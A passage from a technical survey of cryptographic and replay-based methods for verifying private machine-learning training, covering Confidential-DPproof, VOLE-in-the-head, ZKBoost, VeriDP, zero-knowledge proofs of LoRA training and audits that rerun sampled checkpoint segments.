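DP-SGD uses random numbers for the batches and the noise, and neither the developer nor the auditor can safely choose them alone. If the developer chose them, it could pick noise that happens to be small, or train many models and keep the most accurate one, as Arc allows. If the auditor chose or even knew them, it could subtract the noise and learn something about the data.

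Shamsabadi and colleagues solve this by having both sides contribute to a seed, a short random string from which the developer generates all the other random numbers:

1. The developer picks a random string k and sends the auditor a commitment to it.
2. The auditor picks a random string r, signs a hash of the commitment together with r, and sends r and the signature to the developer.
3. The developer uses the seed s = k ⊕ r.

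If k is 1011 and r is 0110, the seed is 1101. The developer fixed k before it saw r, so it could not steer the result. The auditor has never seen k, so every seed looks equally likely to it. Later, the developer proves, without revealing k or s, that it used k ⊕ r with the committed k and the r that the auditor signed.

The developer also has to commit to the dataset before it learns the seed, so it can't tailor the data to the noise. To try a thousand seeds, it would have to ask the auditor for a thousand values of r. This closes the gap in Arc. The developer can still train as many models as it likes without telling the auditor, but it can't get certificates for them.

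To make the noise, the developer expands the seed into pairs of uniformly distributed random numbers u₁ and u₂ and computes

√(−2 ln u₁) · cos(2πu₂),

which follows a normal distribution. The proof covers this calculation too, so the developer can't replace the noise with zeros.

Confidential-DPproof shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches, but the formula for ε assumes that each example enters a batch independently with a fixed probability. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge that the two don't fully match. They say the protocol could prove independent sampling with negligible overhead, but their reported values of ε come from shuffled batches. The proof also doesn't cover the correctness of the privacy formula itself.

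### A hundred hours for a simple model

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as aeroplanes and cats. Accuracy rose with the number of training steps, but so did ε and the time needed for the proof:

| Time | Accuracy on new images | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 80% | 0.18 |
| 25 hours | 88% | 0.28 |
| about 100 hours | 91% | 0.55 |

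The last row corresponds to 225 steps. On handwritten digits, 55 steps with larger batches took about as long and reached 98 percent accuracy with ε = 0.74.

The model in these proofs is a logistic regression with no hidden layers. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. For CIFAR-10, its inputs were 4,096 features that a much deeper neural network had extracted from the photographs. Other researchers had trained that network on public images from ImageNet, a large image collection. The 91 percent accuracy therefore depends heavily on a network whose training Confidential-DPproof does not cover.

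Shamsabadi and colleagues chose this deliberately because they considered proving the training of a complex model too resource-intensive in most settings. The combination also suits differential privacy, because simple models on good features have often been more accurate than large networks trained privately from scratch.

Proving the gradients takes most of the time. One example's gradient took 1.46 seconds with 4,096 features, and a batch had 1,024 examples, so each step took about 25 minutes and all 225 steps took 94 hours. The noise took only 4.6 seconds per step. The time per gradient grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, from 0.09 seconds for 256 features to 3.07 seconds for 8,192.

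Computing overhead remains a serious obstacle. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, put it at more than 1,000 times in some cases for zero-knowledge proofs of private training, even for models with ten million weights. They instead propose a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that runs a program out of reach of the machine's owner and can certify which program it is running. The graphics chips (GPUs) compute the gradients, and the protected area adds the noise, updates the weights and recomputes a random sample of the gradients. Training a language model this way took 4.4 to 14.9 percent longer than ordinary private training.

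The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. The guarantee is also weaker, because a developer who cheats on only a few steps may escape detection. Ge and colleagues found that cheating on fewer than 50 steps gained the developer little or nothing, but they tested only certain kinds of cheating. A proof with tags covers every step and needs no special hardware.

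### Why the proof convinces only the auditor

Completing the protocol gives the auditor strong evidence, but the auditor can't use it to convince anyone else. Suppose the auditor shows a court the developer's value 30, the tag 53 and its own keys 58 and 17. The numbers match, but the auditor could also have written down 31 and calculated the tag 36. It could forge a valid answer to the multiplication check in the same way, or invent the record of an entire session with a developer who never took part.

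This weakness has the same cause as the proof's privacy. The auditor could have made up equally convincing messages without the data, so it learns nothing about the data from the developer's messages.

Shamsabadi writes in the blog post *Brave Research and academic collaborators design a new framework* that an institution can prove its claim to "any interested party", including users, regulators and governments. This is true if each of them acts as the auditor. Anyone who only sees the resulting certificate must trust that the auditor followed the protocol, kept Δ secret and did not collude with the developer. Patients may trust their own health regulator, but a government is unlikely to accept a foreign government's word about a company in that foreign government's territory.

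If the key Δ leaks during the session, the developer can change any number it has entered, so the auditor has to protect Δ for as long as it relies on the tags. An auditor who wants to help the developer can hand over Δ, and no outsider could tell from the record.

Two auditors who don't trust each other need separate sessions, each with its own Δ, because either might pass on a shared key. If ten governments wanted to check the CIFAR-10 training, the developer would have to prove it ten times, at 100 hours each. Each auditor's work also grows in proportion to the computation's length, because the auditor has to update a key for every operation. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend such proofs for convincing a few verifiers of a very large computation.

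*Dishonest Majority Multi-Verifier Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Any Constant Fraction of Corrupted Verifiers*, by Escudero, Polychroniadou and colleagues, presents a protocol that lets one prover convince a known group of verifiers together, even if a large fixed fraction of them are dishonest. Ten governments could use such a protocol, but anyone outside the group would still have to trust its members.

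### VOLE-in-the-head

The key Δ has to stay secret only until the developer has fixed all its answers, because after that the developer can't use it to cheat. Baum, Braun and colleagues use this in *Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge and Post-Quantum Signatures From VOLE-in-the-Head* to turn proofs that rely on a secret key into proofs that anyone can check.

A toy version works modulo 5, so Δ is a number from 0 to 4. The developer picks five random numbers t₀, t₁, t₂, t₃ and t₄ and commits to each of them separately. Their sum is the value x, and the tag is

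M = −(0·t₀ + 1·t₁ + 2·t₂ + 3·t₃ + 4·t₄).

The auditor announces Δ only after the developer has completed its side of the proof with x and M. The developer then opens all the commitments except the one numbered Δ. To compute the key, the auditor multiplies each tᵢ by Δ − i and adds up the results. It doesn't need the unopened number, because that number would be multiplied by Δ − Δ = 0. The sum equals M + Δx, which is the correct key.

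For example, let the five numbers be 2, 4, 1, 3 and 3. Their sum is 13, so x is 3 modulo 5, and M = −27, which is also 3 modulo 5. If the auditor announces Δ = 2, the developer keeps t₂ closed. The auditor computes 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 − 3 × 1 − 3 × 2 = −1, which is 4 modulo 5. This matches M + Δx = 3 + 6 = 9, which is also 4 modulo 5. The auditor still doesn't know x, because t₂ could be anything from 0 to 4.

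A cheating developer would have to guess Δ in advance, and here would be right one time in five. The work grows with the number of possible keys, so the real protocol uses a small set of keys and repeats the procedure many times with independent ones. An extra check ensures that the developer uses the same data each time. The developer generates the random numbers from a tree of seeds, so revealing 255 of 256 numbers takes only eight short strings.

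Since the auditor no longer keeps any secret, the proof doesn't need an auditor. A hash can replace the auditor's random choice, as in the publicly auditable version of SPDZ. The developer derives Δ by hashing everything it has committed to and sent so far, and anyone can then check the proof. Baum and Zok's recent version of the public audit for joint computations uses the same technique.

Public verification makes the proof longer. With a field of about 64 bits, the developer sends about three numbers per multiplication instead of one. For computations on bits, like those in Confidential-DPproof, the developer sends about 16 bits instead of one for each multiplication of two secret bits. The guarantee also becomes computational, because a developer working alone can keep trying new commitments until the hash produces a convenient key. The figures of three and 16 are for proofs in which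 each attempt has at most a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of success, which is too low for repeated attempts to be practical.

The proof's length is the main difficulty for training. If the developer proved every multiplication separately, each example would add about 72 megabytes to the proof for the million-weight network, and anyone checking the proof would have to read all of it.

Converting Confidential-DPproof would take two further changes. It would need a different kind of VOLE, because its current one expands a short list using learning parity with noise, and Baum, Braun and colleagues note that their method doesn't work with that kind. The seed for the noise would also need a new source, with an independent party publishing r after the developer had committed to k. If the developer obtained r from a hash instead, it could try different values of k until it liked the resulting model, and a thousand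 attempts would be enough to find an unusually accurate one.

The technique is also under close examination as part of a digital signature scheme. Its inventors used it to build FAEST, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST advanced FAEST to the third round of its selection process in May 2026 (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). However, a FAEST signature is only about six kilobytes and proves a computation that is tiny compared with training.

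Other researchers have looked for training methods that are easier to check. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* describes a method for convex problems, such as logistic regression. Anyone can verify the method's privacy guarantee with less computation than the fastest known training algorithm takes. *ZKBoost* (2026) proves the training of models made of decision trees. Neither result extends to large neural networks.

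### Data changed before the commitment

Confidential-DPproof starts with the data that the developer enters, so it does not show whether someone manipulated the data beforehand, for example by copying information from one person's record into another's. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, so it protects a person only if their information appears in a single record. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that the shared seed makes manipulation less attractive, because the developer can't predict how the training will turn out. They suggest a proof of proper data handling as future work.

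Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a developer who forges training data can obtain a valid Confidential-DPproof certificate for a model with much weaker privacy than the certificate states. The cryptography works as intended in such a case, because the developer did run DP-SGD on the data it entered.

Luck and colleagues suggest that the people in a dataset could sign their own records. The developer would then have to prove that every record carries a valid signature from a different person. The researchers leave open how to do this efficiently. A hospital could perhaps collect such signatures from its patients, but a developer that trains a language model on billions of web pages would have no one to ask for signatures on most of those pages.

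## ZKBoost and the price of public verification

Most of the hundred hours needed to produce a Confidential-DPproof certificate go into repeating the gradient calculations under the auditor's tags. For some kinds of model, a developer can prove the result of training without repeating the training. *ZKBoost*, which Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues published in February 2026, does this for XGBoost, a program that trains decision trees on tables of data. Banks use XGBoost to detect fraud. As in Confidential-DPproof, the developer holds tagged values and only the auditor holds the key Δ.

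### How XGBoost chooses its questions

A decision tree sends each example through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. To make a prediction, it combines the leaf numbers from all the trees into a score z and converts z into a probability p.

Suppose a bank has four past borrowers with incomes of 50,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000, and the two poorer ones defaulted. Write y = 1 for a default and y = 0 otherwise. Before the first tree, p is 1/2 for everyone. XGBoost computes g = p − y and h = p(1 − p) for each borrower, so g is 0.5 for the two who repaid and −0.5 for the two who defaulted, and h is always 0.25. It then rates every possible question by its gain:

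gain = ½ · [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ.

G and H are the totals of g and h, and the subscripts L and R stand for the borrowers the question sends left and right. The settings λ and γ discourage needlessly complicated trees. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, asking whether the income exceeds 30,000 separates the two groups perfectly and has a gain of 0.67. Asking whether it exceeds 45,000 has a gain of only 0.17. XGBoost picks the question with the largest gain and repeats the search in each branch. Each leaf then gets the number G/(H + λ), which here is 0.67 for the borrowers who repaid and −0.67 for the others. XGBoost multiplies this number by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the score.

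### Checking the trees from the leaves up

Repeating this search inside a proof would take a great deal of work. The proof must not reveal which examples go down which branch, so the developer would have to sort them in secret at every node. It would also have to finish each tree before starting the next. ZKBoost avoids both problems by starting from the finished trees:

1. The developer tags the dataset, the trees and the leaf that each example reaches in each tree. The proof checks these leaves against the trees' questions, and works out the score that every example had before each tree.
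2. From the scores, the proof computes g and h for every example and adds them up in each leaf. The totals at a higher node are the sums of the totals at the two nodes under it.
3. With the totals for every node, the proof checks that each question has the largest possible gain and that each leaf holds the right number.

All the scores are available after step 1, so the developer can prove the trees in parallel. Melissaris and colleagues show that a set of trees passes verification if and only if XGBoost's training procedure would have produced it from the same data. A fixed rule for breaking ties ensures there is only one such set. Since the procedure uses no random numbers, the developer can't try many random seeds and keep the best model, as it can in Arc. The developer can still try different datasets or settings.

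The shape of a tree could reveal something about the data, because XGBoost stops splitting a branch when no question has a positive gain. ZKBoost therefore fills out every tree with dummy questions that send all examples to the right. The proof shows that the dummies appear only where they should, without revealing where they are.

Step 2 also needs an efficient way to add up values by group. Earlier work simulated a computer's memory, reading a total, increasing it and writing it back for each example. ZKBoost uses an identity between fractions instead. If three examples with the values 5, 3 and 4 belong to groups 1, 2 and 1, the totals are 9 and 3, and

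5/(X + 1) + 3/(X + 2) + 4/(X + 1) = 9/(X + 1) + 3/(X + 2)

for every X. With a wrong total, the two sides differ at almost every X, so testing one random X is enough. This made the step three to four times faster.

### Valid tags on a false comparison

Tags authenticate remainders modulo p, but XGBoost works with ordinary numbers, and a dishonest developer can exploit the mismatch. To compare two gains x and y, the proof must establish the sign of z = x − y. Take p = 101 and suppose all differences lie between −24 and 24. Modulo 101, the non-negative differences remain 0 to 24, and the negative ones become 77 to 100. The leading digit of a seven-digit binary number stands for 64, so it is 1 for every negative difference and 0 for the rest. The developer enters the seven digits and proves that they represent z modulo 101.

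If z is 5, the correct digits are 0000101. But the digits 1101010 represent 106, which is also 5 modulo 101, and their leading digit is 1. All the tags are valid and all the multiplication checks pass, but the comparison wrongly shows x as smaller than y. A developer could use this to get a tree accepted even though its questions do not have the largest gain.

Melissaris and colleagues close this gap by using a prime p of the form 2ⁿ − 1, such as 2⁶¹ − 1. The largest number with n binary digits is then p, so only 0 has two representations, all zeros and all ones. They also check that the leading digit is 0 whenever z is 0. This check adds two tagged values and three multiplications to each comparison, whereas an earlier remedy almost doubled the work.

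Division has a similar weakness. Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3 with remainder 2, and the proof checks that 3 × 5 + 2 = 17. But 23 × 5 + 3 = 118, which is also 17 modulo 101, so a developer could claim that the answer is 23. Checking that the remainder is smaller than the divisor wouldn't catch this, because 3 is smaller than 5. The proof also has to show that the quotient is small enough to keep quotient × divisor + remainder below p.

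In principle, every intermediate value needs a range check of this kind. The checks inside comparisons and divisions already limit most values in ZKBoost, which adds others for the leaf numbers and gains. ZKBoost notes that its limits suit XGBoost but may not be enough for division in general. Anyone who adapts the method to another training algorithm therefore has to repeat the analysis. If they miss a check, a false result can pass however large p is, because the developer doesn't need to forge a tag.

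Software can leave similar gaps. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured several proof systems, including a revised public version of zkLLM, which proves that a language model produced a given output. They found that the revised code does not tie the claim it proves to the values of the weights, so a proof still passes after someone changes the weights.

### Why the training has to use fixed-point numbers

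Ordinary XGBoost uses floating-point numbers, which lose small amounts in rounding. In the common 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. The totals G and H can therefore depend on the order in which a processor adds the values. If two questions have almost the same gain, this difference can change which one XGBoost chooses, and every later tree may change too. An auditor would have no single correct sequence of intermediate results to check the model against.

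Reproducing floating-point arithmetic bit by bit in a proof takes hundreds or thousands of constraints per operation, so Melissaris and colleagues wrote a version of XGBoost that uses fixed-point numbers and always rounds down. They also simplified the formula that converts a score z to a probability. They replaced the usual 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) with (z + 2)/4 between −2 and 2, 0 below that range and 1 above it. At z = 0.2 both formulas give 0.55, but at z = 2 the usual one gives 0.88 and the simplified one gives 1.

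Despite these changes, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary XGBoost in all tests. With 100 trees of depth 5, the fixed-point version predicted credit card defaults with 81.9 percent accuracy, against 81.7 percent for ordinary XGBoost. On a dataset about people's incomes, it was 0.7 to 1 point less accurate in all four settings, which looks like a small but real loss. A bank that already uses an ordinary XGBoost model would have to retrain it with the fixed-point version, since the old trees would probably fail the proof.

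### Time and traffic

The tests used 100 trees of depth 5, with one processor thread on each side. The long-distance connection had a fifth of the local network's bandwidth and a round-trip time of 60 milliseconds.

| Dataset | Features | Time, local network | Time, long distance | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 19 minutes | 32 minutes | 52 GB |
| Credit card default | 23 | 22 minutes | 38 minutes | 61 GB |
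| Forest cover | 54 | 53 minutes | 93 minutes | 154 GB |

The breast cancer dataset has 569 examples and the credit card dataset has 30,001, yet the proofs take almost the same time because most of the work goes into comparing possible questions. A tree of depth 5 has 31 questions, and XGBoost considers a fixed number of thresholds for each feature. With 128 thresholds, as in the accuracy tests, 100 trees on the breast cancer data require calculating about 12 million gains. Each gain involves divisions, and each division takes seven comparisons.

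Ordinary XGBoost took about 0.2 seconds to train on the credit card data. The proof took about 20 minutes, roughly 6,000 times as long, although the two timings may come from different machines. That is still acceptable for a model that a bank retrains every few months. The 61 GB of traffic is a bigger inconvenience, because the auditor has to stay online and process all of it.

### Comparing ZKBoost with Sparrow

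Sparrow, which Pappas and Papadopoulos published in 2024, proves the training of random forests and lets anyone check the result. A random forest also consists of decision trees, but each tree learns independently from a random sample of the data. Melissaris and colleagues adapted their protocol to random forests in order to compare the two, using 64 trees of depth 5:

| Examples | Sparrow | ZKBoost, local network | ZKBoost, long distance |
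|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 18 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 65,536 | 45 minutes | 10 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 262,144 | 155 minutes | 26 minutes | 53 minutes |

ZKBoost is about three to six times faster on a local network and two to three times faster over a long distance, even though it does extra work to hide the shape of the trees and make stricter range checks.

However, part of ZKBoost's speed comes from how it adds up totals, not from the secret key. Sparrow simulates memory to do this, while ZKBoost uses an identity between fractions, which takes less work. Publicly verifiable systems can use this kind of identity too, so the comparison probably overstates the slowdown from public verification.

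Which method is faster also depends on the number of verifiers. For the largest dataset, one Sparrow proof takes as long as six ZKBoost sessions on a local network, or three over a long distance. If ten regulators each wanted to check the model with their own key, one public proof would take the developer less time than ten ZKBoost sessions.

### Proofs without a secret key

A public proof replaces the secret key with random challenges made by hashing the developer's commitments. Most proofs of neural network training also use sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a very long sum to a claim about a single value.

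Suppose the developer has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. The numbers are the values of

f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

when x and y are each 0 or 1. All calculations are modulo 101.

1. The developer adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + x. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 8 + 9 = 17, as claimed.
2. The random challenge is x = 10. The claim is now that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 18.
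3. The developer sends f(10, y) = −7 + 32y. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets −7 + 25 = 18, as claimed.
4. The random challenge is y = 4. The claim is now that f(10, 4) = −7 + 128 = 121, which is 20 modulo 101. The developer proves this from its polynomial commitment to f.

If the developer had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the random challenge would almost certainly leave the developer with another false claim. The same would happen in the next round, and in the end the commitment would not open to the value the developer needs.

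Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of this kind, so the method suits neural networks. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds that networks are built in layers, and that sumcheck-based systems handle layered computations well.

If the developer proved each training step separately, the verifier would still have 100,000 proofs to check. Recursive composition avoids this. Checking a proof is a computation, so the developer can prove that it checked one. The proof for step 500 shows that step 500 was correct and that the developer has checked a valid proof for step 499, which covers step 498, and so on. The verifier checks only the last proof, whose size does not depend on the number of steps. The developer could not do this with ordinary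 tag-based proofs, because checking them requires Δ, which the developer must not know.

### VeriDP

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) applies these techniques to DP-SGD, the private training method that Confidential-DPproof certifies. The developer commits to the dataset with a Merkle tree, hashing the examples, then hashing those hashes in groups, and repeating until one short string remains. The proof for each training step shows that the examples belong to this tree, that the developer shortened the gradients and added the declared noise, and that the previous step has a valid proof.

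On a single processor core, 20 batches took 53 seconds for a network with about 100,000 weights and 86 minutes for ResNet18, an image-recognition network with 11 million weights. In both cases, the final proof was around 4 kilobytes and took 3 to 5 milliseconds to check. Memory was the main obstacle to larger experiments.

In this comparison, public verification does not seem to add proving time. Xia and colleagues report that VeriDP's proving time is up to 8.5 seconds per training example. Confidential-DPproof needed 1.46 seconds for each gradient of a logistic regression with 4,096 features and ten categories, or about 41,000 weights. VeriDP took about six times as long for a model with 270 times as many weights. The hardware differed, but VeriDP probably took less time per weight mainly because it uses fixed-point numbers, while Confidential-DPproof proves floating-point operations bit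 by bit.

VeriDP's check on the random noise is also weaker. It takes the auditor's part of the seed from a hash, which would let a developer search for a convenient seed before publishing anything. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that the developer's commitment to its own part prevents this, but acknowledge some remaining risk and suggest adding outside randomness or publishing the commitment before training starts.

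The security level behind the timings is also unclear. The paper reports using a 255-bit prime in the experiments, but it also names a 61-bit prime as the default and warns that this may be too small for some uses. A small prime is riskier in a public proof than in ZKBoost, because a developer can try to forge a public proof in private as many times as it likes.

### From small networks to language models

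*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, an early system that combined sumcheck with recursive composition. For VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million weights, each training step on 16 images took 22 minutes to prove. Liang and colleagues cite about 15 minutes. Even at that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

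*zkDL*, by Sun, Bai and colleagues, brought the proving time below one second per step for an eight-layer network of similar size, with 64 images per step. It uses a GPU and proves many layers and steps together. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, normally prevents this because it is neither an addition nor a multiplication. So the developer commits to the absolute value a of each ReLU input and to a bit s, which is 1 if the input is positive. The input is then a(2s − 1), the output is as, and the gradient is multiplied by s, so the proof needs only additions and multiplications for these steps. It also has to show that a is non-negative, which takes another range check. These commitments fix the inputs and outputs of every layer, so the developer no longer has to prove the layers in order and can combine similar matrix products into one large sumcheck.

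Recursive proofs have also become faster. In *SUMMER*, Li and Fan (2025) prove the training of a 12-million-weight recurrent neural network that reads text one character at a time. Each training step takes 70.1 seconds to prove. Using Merkle trees to combine the proofs makes the prover 8.5 times faster than a conventional recursive method. The final proof is 165 kilobytes and takes 20 milliseconds to check.

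For large language models, researchers have so far proved only a limited kind of training, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved single LoRA steps with a system later renamed VeriLoRA. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving one step on one example took 249 seconds. The commitments took another 554 seconds to make and totaled 233 megabytes. Verification took 3.7 seconds.

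The table compares the largest or most typical result for each system.

| System | Who can verify | Model | Prover's time | Proof or traffic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-DPproof | Auditor with the key | Logistic regression, 4,096 features | About 100 hours for 225 steps | Grows with the run | Floating-point, as bits |
| ZKBoost | Auditor with the key | 100 trees, credit card data | 22 minutes for the whole model | 61 GB of traffic | Fixed-point |
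| Sparrow | Anyone | 64 trees, 262,144 examples | 155 minutes for the whole model | Short proof | Whole numbers modulo p |
| VeriDP | Anyone | ResNet18, 11 million weights | 86 minutes for 20 batches | 4 KB | Fixed-point |
| Kaizen | Anyone | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 22 minutes per step | 1.4 MB | Fixed-point |
| zkDL | Anyone, with hashed challenges | 8 layers, 10 million weights | Under 1 second per step | Grows more slowly than the run | Fixed-point |
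| SUMMER | Anyone | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70 seconds per step | 165 KB | Fixed-point |
| VeriLoRA | Anyone, with hashed challenges | LoRA on 13 billion weights | 249 seconds per step, plus 554 for commitments | 233 MB of commitments per step | Fixed-point |

In zkDL and VeriLoRA, the verifier supplies the random challenges during the proof, but a hash could supply them instead.

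VeriLoRA does not combine its steps recursively. Over 100,000 steps, the commitments alone would take up 23 terabytes. Xia and colleagues measured longer verification times than the original paper reported. With a 13-billion-weight model and an example of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), one step took 327 seconds to prove and 47 seconds to verify. At that rate, verifying 100,000 steps would take 54 days. A newer system called VFT can combine the proofs into one certificate. According to Xia and colleagues, it needs 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, and less than 0.2 seconds for verification, but the size of the model is not known.

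For a model with 7 billion weights, Xia and colleagues found that proving a LoRA step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as carrying it out. One reason is that AI chips are fast because they work with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while VeriLoRA's commitments use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof is also slow because it has to cover every intermediate result. For one step of the 7-billion-weight model, these data would fill about 2.9 terabytes, so the prover processes one layer at a time.

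Number formats better suited to the hardware could reduce this overhead. Xia and colleagues cite a company, Attestable, that reports proving the output of a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens per second on one GPU, using a method that works directly on 8-bit integers. But that model was already trained, and it remains an open question whether training can use such a simple format without losing accuracy.

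Another way to save work is to prove only the result of training. Liang and colleagues' proof covers a finished model's score but not the training steps, so the length of training doesn't affect how long the proof takes. For a 13-billion-weight model, the proof took 131 seconds for the main operations.

Proofs of training are far from frontier scale, by a rough estimate. A LoRA step takes about four arithmetic operations per weight and token, so VeriLoRA proves around 10¹⁴ operations in 327 seconds. At that speed, proving a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about a million years on one GPU, or ten years on 100,000 GPUs. Full training would take longer because it also computes gradients for the weights that LoRA leaves unchanged.

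## Auditing a run by repeating parts of it

Proving a LoRA step can take thousands of times as much computing as the step itself. Rerunning the step takes only about as much computing as the original, and a verifier checking a sample has to repeat only a small part of the run. In a replay audit, the developer keeps a record of the training. The verifier picks segments at random, reruns them on ordinary AI chips and compares the results with the record. This requires no tags or secret key. Like a covert adversary in Aumann and Lindell's protocol, a developer who cheats risks being caught, because the verifier may pick the segment in which the developer cheated.

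Jia and colleagues introduced the idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to settle disputes over who owns a model. The real owner can show the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), while a thief would need a lot of computing to forge them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea so that governments could check whether a developer has followed rules on training. The developer would have to keep a transcript of the data, the settings and the checkpoints. Choi and colleagues then pointed out that a developer has more reason than a thief to work hard on a forgery. A thief gains nothing if forging the record takes more computing than training the model, but a developer hiding forbidden data may be willing to use far more.

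### Committing first, choosing afterwards

A replay audit has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the code and the settings. A hash of the data supplies the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at the end of every segment, say every 100 steps, and commits to all of them with a Merkle tree. A checkpoint contains the weights and the optimizer state.
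3. Once the commitments are public, a random draw selects the segments to audit.
4. For each selected segment, the developer hands over the data and the checkpoints at both ends. The verifier re-runs the steps from the first checkpoint, on hardware it trusts, and compares its result with the second.

Choi and colleagues use the hash in step 1 to rule out fake starting weights and made-up training examples whose gradients push the weights in the direction the developer wants. Changing a single bit of the data changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the developer can't know what the weights will be when training reaches a particular example. The developer may still add a random number of its own to the seed, so it can train many models and pick one, as in Arc.

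The hash works only if the data exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own data during training, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap because developers now use the method heavily.

Storage limits how short the segments can be, because shorter segments mean less work for the verifier on each query but more checkpoints to store. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the developer publishes only hashes of the weights and opens the ones a verifier asks for, but it still has to store all the weights. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) save space by drawing segments after each pass through the data, so that the trainer can delete the checkpoints it no longer needs. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests, but they warn that a trainer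 who knows the verifier will draw ten segments in total can fake everything after the tenth. They suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the trainer can't use earlier draws to predict later ones.

The segments must also form a chain. The first must start from the declared weights, each later one must start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, and the last must end with the delivered model. Without this rule, a developer could submit segments from an honest run and deliver a different model.

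Even with a chain, a developer can join the beginning of one run to the end of another, and only the segment at the join will be false. A random draw will probably miss it, so Choi and colleagues add tests that cover every segment. The weights usually jump at the join, so the verifier can look for unusually large changes. The developer might hide the jump by inserting invented checkpoints between the two runs. The verifier can test for these because a model predicts examples better just after it has trained on them, and invented checkpoints don't show this effect. In experiments with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, testing one percent of the examples was enough to reveal such forgeries. These tests add about 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training.

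### The odds of catching an altered segment

Suppose a run has K segments, the developer has altered m of them, and the verifier replays q. The audit misses the cheating only if every selected segment is honest. The first is honest with probability (K − m)/K, the second with probability (K − m − 1)/(K − 1), and so on, so the verifier detects the cheating with probability

1 − (K − m)/K × (K − m − 1)/(K − 1) × … × (K − m − q + 1)/(K − q + 1).

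With one altered segment, this simplifies to q/K. When q is much smaller than K, it is close to 1 − (1 − m/K)^q.

The table shows the formula's results for an audit of 100 of 1,000 segments. The last column gives the penalty at which cheating is no longer profitable on average, assuming the developer gains $10 million if it goes undetected. With a detection probability of ε, that penalty is (1 − ε)/ε times the gain.

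| Altered segments | Probability of detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $90 million |
| 10 | 65% | $5.3 million |
| 50 | 99.6% | $45,000 |

Because the deterrence factor is a minimum, this audit has only ε = 1/10, even though it would almost certainly catch a developer who altered 50 segments. To raise ε to 95 percent, the verifier would have to replay 950 of the 1,000 segments. A SPDZ tag check with a 60-bit prime almost never misses a change, whether the developer alters one value or a million, so a penalty of far less than a cent would outweigh a $10 million gain.

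Replay works better against developers who skip a large share of the work. If a developer has faked 10 percent of the segments, the verifier can catch it with 95 percent probability by replaying 29 randomly chosen segments, however long the run is. If the developer has faked 1 percent, the verifier needs to replay 299.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on small networks with up to 500,000 weights. The trainer cheated by stopping early and filling the rest of the record with copies of its last checkpoint, and the verifier replayed ten segments. When the trainer skipped 10 percent of the steps, 31 to 49 percent of runs passed, depending on the type of network, compared with at most 35 percent under the formula. Nearly all the excess over 35 percent came from chance in which segments the verifier drew. At 30 percent skipped, 2 to 4 percent of runs passed, and at 50 percent none did.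 But in their setup, a trainer who tampered with a single segment had only a 1.5 to 12 percent chance of being caught.

A malicious developer may need to tamper with only one segment. *OVIG*, a scheme for auditing training by replay, includes an experiment with runs of 10,000 steps. Manipulating 100 steps for each target changed the model's answer on all ten targets, while its overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal such a change, and a random audit would probably miss it too.

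### OVIG

*OVIG* covers a model owner who hires a cloud provider to train an existing model further. The owner publishes the starting model, the data, the training rule and every setting needed to repeat the run. The provider trains the model and commits to the checkpoints and the final weights. A committee then audits a random selection of segments, which depends on the provider's commitments and on public randomness that appears only after the provider has committed. Every member replays every selected segment, and the majority decides. The provider gets paid only if all the selected segments pass.

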